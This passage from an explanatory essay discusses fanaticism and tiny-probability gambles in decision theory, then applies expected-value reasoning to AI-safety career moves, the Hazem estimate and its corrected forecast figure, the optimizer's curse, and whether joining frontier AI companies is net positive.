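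Fanatics also seem easy to rob. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If a happy day and the wallet are each worth 1 unit, the offer is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 units, and Pascal hands the wallet over. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

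Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows. That is a sensible reply to muggers, but it doesn't help when the odds are known. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *On expected utility, part 2* (2022) that the mugging involves an adversary and a made-up probability, while a draw from a ludicrously large urn involves neither. A fanatic should still trade a certain good for one winning ball in 10¹⁰⁰ if the prize is big enough.

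Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason not to ignore a 1% chance, but they are much weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, since someone who ignored every chance that small would almost certainly never regret it.

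Wilkinson answers the objection that one life is too short for long shots to succeed by saying that the risks average out over countless people's choices. This argument can't justify Cowen's game, because a single loss would wipe out everyone who might have won later.

### The devil's tickets

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid, using the example of a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After 693 swaps, the ticket has about a 50% chance of working. After 50,000, the chance is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

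Beckstead and Thomas call someone who makes every swap "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical. They call someone who stops "timid", meaning that at some point no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning. The third option is to have intransitive preferences, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Such a person might pay for every swap and then pay again to get the original ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined towards this option and concentrate on the other two.

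Refusing Cowen's coin does not make a person timid, because a 49% risk of destroying everything is more than a slight drop in the chance of a good outcome. But anyone who is never timid and has transitive preferences must accept the coin if the prize is large enough.

The usual way to be timid is to bound utility, which means capping how much any outcome can matter. If nothing could be more than ten times as good as the Earth carrying on as it is, then no gamble with less than a 10% chance of success is worth risking the Earth for. Buchak's kind of risk aversion is not enough without a cap, because it gives a tiny probability less weight but never zero, so a large enough prize can still justify the gamble.

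A ceiling on value leads to strange choices even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the maximum. One coin flip gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Someone who accepts this ceiling prefers the first flip, because the extra happy years count for almost nothing and the extra hour of misery still matters. Boredom might put a ceiling on the value of a single life, but it is harder to believe that saving people's lives matters less once enough other people have been saved.

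If the ceiling applies to the whole world's value, the importance of helping people today could also depend on how well things went in the distant past or in other galaxies. Another problem, Wilkinson argues, is that opponents of fanaticism can prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned about some remote event, such as one in ancient India.

The other way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, which is close to what Constantin recommends. But any outcome can be divided into less likely ones, so someone following this rule could ignore even a certain year of happy life by describing it as a trillion slightly different years, each with a negligible probability. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Any cutoff still produces odd results, though.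 Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff would be no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

A cutoff doesn't protect the player in Cowen's game either. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million, and otherwise maximizes expected value, would refuse a package of 21 flips, because the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 1.4 million. But if the flips were offered one at a time, the same person would accept every one, because a 51% chance is well above the cutoff.

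Recklessness also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. In some versions of the St. Petersburg game, a reckless person must value the gamble above every prize it could pay, and so would be disappointed by any result. Such a person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Wilkinson thinks these conclusions are easier to accept than the alternatives, while Beckstead and Thomas think both sides have serious problems.

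### When a long shot is worth it

People can accept some long shots without settling this dispute. Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second option saves ten lives on average but fails 99 times in 100. He thinks the long shot is clearly better, and gives three arguments that don't assume people should maximize expected value.

One argument for accepting breaks the long shot into ordinary gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving any given number of people for certain and flipping a coin to save twice as many or nobody. After seven such flips, they should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better, since it is more likely to succeed and saves more people. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument leads to fanaticism if the doubling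 can continue without limit, which is one reason he is interested in bounded utility.

Another argument uses an urn with 100 balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the 1,000, has no reason to care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, because both are equally likely to be drawn. The same is true of everyone else, so the rescues can be spread out until each ball saves ten people. Now ten people are certain to live, which is better than one person being certain to live. A critic could answer that spreading out the rescues matters because it removes the 99% chance that everybody dies.

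Carlsmith's third argument is based on what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The long shot gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would choose it. For altruists, this is the most persuasive of the three arguments, though it is weaker if everyone already knows whom the safe option would save, since that person would object. Carlsmith doubts that knowing this should matter.

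The same test counts against Cowen's game. Everyone alive would go from certain survival to a 51% chance of it, and the people who stand to gain would exist only if the coin landed the right way. Nobody on Earth would have a selfish reason to vote for the game, unlike the drowning swimmers, who would all vote for Carlsmith's long shot.

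## How is the idea used in AI-safety career and strategy choices?

An engineer deciding whether to leave a steady job for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, has to guess most of the odds that would be given in a thought experiment. MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, worked out what such an engineer would have to believe for the move to be worth trying. Careers organizations, especially 80,000 Hours, encourage these moves, and MacKinlay argued that nobody had the data to tell whether their advice was doing good.

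### Alice's six months

MacKinlay's example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to go six months without pay while she applies for AI-safety jobs, and she can go back to her old job if she doesn't get one.

The model compares a burn rate with a gain rate. The burn rate is what she would lose by searching for a year. The gain rate is the number of openings she can apply for in a year, times her chance of getting each one, times what a new job would be worth to her. Her search is +EV if the gain rate is higher.

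To value a job, Alice adds up her pay, her donations and the good she does at work, all in dollars. The yearly surplus is the new job's total minus the old one's. She then divides the surplus by a discount rate, which is higher if she expects the job to matter for less time. Setting the two rates equal gives:

break-even chance per application = (burn rate × discount rate) / (openings per year × yearly surplus)

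In MacKinlay's example, a failed search costs $25,000, so the burn rate is $50,000 a year. For the other inputs, suppose Alice now takes home $180,000 a year and donates another $18,000, a total of $198,000. In the new job she would earn $120,000, stop donating, and do good that she values at $100,000 a year. That totals $220,000, a surplus of $22,000 a year over her current job. If she expects the surplus to last about three years, the discount rate is one third. With 24 openings a year, she breaks even if each application has a 3.2% chance of success.

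At that chance, 12 applications in six months give her about a 32% chance of an offer, so a search that fails two times in three can be worth making. But this depends heavily on the $100,000 figure, which is the number she knows least about. If the job does $90,000 of good a year, the break-even chance rises to 5.8%. Below $78,000, there is no surplus, and the search isn't worth making whatever its chance of success.

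The amount Alice has saved doesn't appear in the formula, because each month of searching is the same bet as the month before. That holds only if her applications are independent, which MacKinlay calls optimistic. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 6.5% chance per application or a weak one with a 0.5% chance. Her average chance is 3.5%, so she should start searching. After six rejections, she is more likely to be a weak candidate and her chance is down to about 2.9%, so she should go back to work with half her savings unspent.

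MacKinlay also points out that if the search fails, Alice would have done better to donate the $25,000. That is true, but the comparison leaves out the cases where the search succeeds, and a poker player who considered only the losing outcomes would never call a bet.

### What the move is worth to everyone else

MacKinlay then asks whether the field gains from Alice's search. This calculation leaves out her salary and includes only donations and the good that people do at work.

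Suppose Alice has a 4% chance of an offer per application, so her search is +EV by her own measure. If the employer would otherwise hire someone who does $90,000 of good a year, hiring Alice adds only $10,000, and her charities lose $18,000. If she gets no offer, they lose $9,000 over the six months. The causes she cares about do worse either way, unless the person she displaces finds something almost as useful to do.

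The gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends on how talent is distributed. Outstanding people in a light-tailed pool are rare and only moderately better than other good applicants, while a few people in a heavy-tailed pool are many times better than everyone else. In the table, the value of the person hired is fixed at $100,000 a year and the runner-up's value varies. The last column shows Alice's surplus if she counts only the difference she makes.

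| Applicants | Runner-up's value | Difference Alice makes | Gain to her causes after lost donations | Alice's own surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close runner-up | $90,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 | −$68,000 |
| Light tail (exponential, 25 applicants) | $73,800 | $26,200 | +$8,200 | −$51,800 |
| Heavy tail (Fréchet, shape 2) | $50,000 | $50,000 | +$32,000 | −$28,000 |
| Very heavy tail (Fréchet, shape 1.2) | $16,700 | $83,300 | +$65,300 | +$5,300 |

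In the two middle rows, Alice's causes would gain if she got the job, but the pay cut would leave her worse off overall. So a choice can be good for the public and bad for the person making it, or the reverse.

Crowding matters too. If talent follows an exponential distribution, the winner's average lead over the runner-up stays the same however many people apply. With a Fréchet distribution of shape 2, four times as many applicants double the winner's average lead but cut each person's chance of winning to a quarter, so one more applicant adds half as much as before. In one heavy-tailed version of MacKinlay's model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people acting on their own estimates would keep joining until there were about 178,000, largely because each of them gives up so little by making another application. These totals depend on a distribution of talent that nobody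 has measured.

AI safety is getting more crowded. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Someone in Alice's position can improve the bet by applying before she resigns. If that cuts her burn rate from $50,000 to $5,000 a year, her break-even chance falls to about 0.3%, and her charities lose no donations while she looks.

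### Putting a price on a career

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to calculate how much good one more safety researcher does. Hazem (2026), in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, concluded that such a career was worth about $5 million a year in donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. Hazem meant the figure as a floor, based on deliberately skeptical assumptions:

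| Input | Value | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited by mistake to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Cut in that risk for each doubling of safety research | 5% | An online commenter's suggestion of 5–10% |
| Research one graduate adds | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | 3.6 working years before human-level AI, adjusted for inexperience |
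| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | A judgment call |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Mostly future births, discounted for other dangers |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $5,400 | A GiveWell-based $4,000, raised because AI might soon make the donation redundant |

Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplied by 5% and by 0.75%, the estimated reduction in the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 16 million. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 5,500 lives, or 1,650 after multiplying by the 30% adjustment. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost about $8.9 million, or $2.5 million for each working year. Hazem's calculator gives about twice as much, probably because it calculates one of the steps differently.

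A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, not 0.75%. Hazem could not say where the 0.75% had come from, but had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the figure. The result is roughly proportional to this estimate, so the correction multiplies the result by about 33, to around $170 million a year. Hazem left the post up with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

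The error made safety careers look worse than the cited forecast implied, so correcting it strengthens Hazem's case. But the true value could be below $5 million, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm. Commenters argued that some past safety work had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Suppose there is a 60% chance that doubling the research cuts the risk by 5% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 5%. The average cut is then 1%, and the $5 million falls to $1 million. If the two chances are equal, the career's expected value is zero, and if harm is more likely, the career is -EV.

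The 30% figure is also shaky. Hazem supported it by noting that applications to MATS were growing faster than the number of working researchers. By itself, that suggests new researchers are becoming easier to replace. It supports the 30% figure only if few applicants are good enough to hire.

The choice of baseline also matters. Donors who accept Hazem's assumptions have little reason to give to GiveWell's charities, since they could fund safety research instead. If $200,000 a year pays for another equally good researcher, a donor can match the career for that amount rather than $5 million.

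### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Someone who makes this kind of estimate for many careers and picks the highest will tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 10, meaning it is typically off by about 10 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about +15 on average. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favors options whose errors happened to be upward. Statisticians call this the "optimizer's curse".

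The remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for options of that kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. Suppose career changes are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of +40 with a standard error of 30 should shrink to +4, while an estimate of +20 with a standard error of 5 should shrink only to +16. The second career is the better choice, even though its original estimate was half as high. If the average career change were worth −10, the +40 would shrink to −5, making the first career -EV.

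This is less of a problem for poker players because they can check their estimates over thousands of hands, whereas a person choosing a career may never find out how much risk they reduced.

### Working at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the most capable models and employ many safety researchers. Informed people disagree about whether taking a job at one of these companies is +EV or -EV for the world.

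In guidance it rewrote in 2024, 80,000 Hours said that some jobs at AI companies may be the best way for a person to reduce the danger from AI, while others could be extremely harmful. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to bring very powerful AI closer. But it thinks someone in a safety or security role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, partly because insiders have stronger models and more computing power.

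Others say no to every engineer who asks about joining a frontier company, and they advise people who already work at one to move elsewhere. They argue that the companies use safety work to improve their products and to excuse building more powerful ones. Their favorite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots far easier to sell.

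At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he calls the company "net positive in expectation" but admits he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He thinks a leading company can set good safety practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race.

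He doesn't think the decision depends on that judgment, because one person's work can help even at a company that does harm overall. He acknowledges that Anthropic already employs a large fraction of the people who worry most about AI safety, and that he is adding to this concentration. He also worries that colleagues, salary and company shares could distort his views. He negotiated the right to publish without approval unless he is writing about his own work at Anthropic, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wants.

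Much of the disagreement is about how much safety work speeds up AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of the research on making AI follow human intentions still reduces risk on balance, even when it also makes AI more useful. Those who always say no think the companies have no workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, so extra time is worth more than anything the companies would learn by continuing. If they are right, even a small acceleration can outweigh a good research result.

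People also disagree about how much influence an employee can have. Opponents point out that many safety-minded people have already left OpenAI, that new hires see little sensitive information, and that any company that slows down loses ground to competitors. Carlsmith's argument depends less on winning disputes inside the company, because he was joining to work directly on Claude's intended character, a job he thinks suits him especially well. But he takes seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from AI that ignores instructions about its character, however well written.

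Replaceability alone can change the sign of a job's expected value. Imagine a job that does 6 units of good and 10 of harm. If the company would otherwise leave it empty, taking it is worth −4. If the next candidate would do 2 units of good and the same harm, taking it is worth +4, because the world gets −4 instead of −8. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument that someone else would fill the job anyway. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of skilled people, so an extra one probably means more work gets done. An offer is also some evidence that the applicant would do the job better than the next person, so if the work is harmful, the applicant may do more harm.

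A job with positive expected value may still be worse than the alternative. *Jay Bailey's Shortform* compares a job at a frontier AI lab with a post Bailey expected to take at Australia's new AI safety institute. He put the expected value of the institute job "well above zero", so positive expected value alone would not make the frontier job the better choice. Drake Thomas agrees that the size of the effect matters, but thinks frontier work has such large effects that a job with positive expected value will often beat many alternatives.

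Writers on AI careers and strategy use the poker players' idea but rarely the label "+EV". Thomas refers to the "sign bit", the part of a stored number that marks it as positive or negative, and MacKinlay refers to pivots that are "negative EV".

### When a company places the bet

If Alice's search fails, she bears most of the loss herself, but an AI company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does. Suppose releasing a model gives a company a 90% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $5 billion. The release has an expected value of +$8.5 billion for the company. If failure would also cost outsiders $200 billion, the expected value for everyone combined is −$11.5 billion.

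Outsiders can also gain. If success brought them $30 billion in better medicine and cheaper services, the total would be +$15.5 billion, making the release +EV for the world. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer if the release fails, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to take the risk.

Companies can also make a choice look +EV by picking a convenient baseline. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the existing companies race, and a more careful newcomer would lower it to 9% by joining them. Joining is +EV compared with staying out. But if an agreement to slow down would have lowered the chance to 2%, joining looks much worse, especially if one more competitor makes the agreement harder to reach. Carlsmith wants work on both slowing down and learning how to make AI safe, and thinks it unwise to rely on a long global pause instead of the latter. Critics answer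 that the companies have strong reasons to resist any limits on them.

A problem similar to the optimizer's curse arises when several companies can each take the same risk. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model is truly worth −5 to the world, and ten companies independently estimate its value with a standard error of 10. Each has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is +EV. If any company can go ahead alone, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will. If a release required at least six of the ten to be in favor, the chance of a release would be about 5%.
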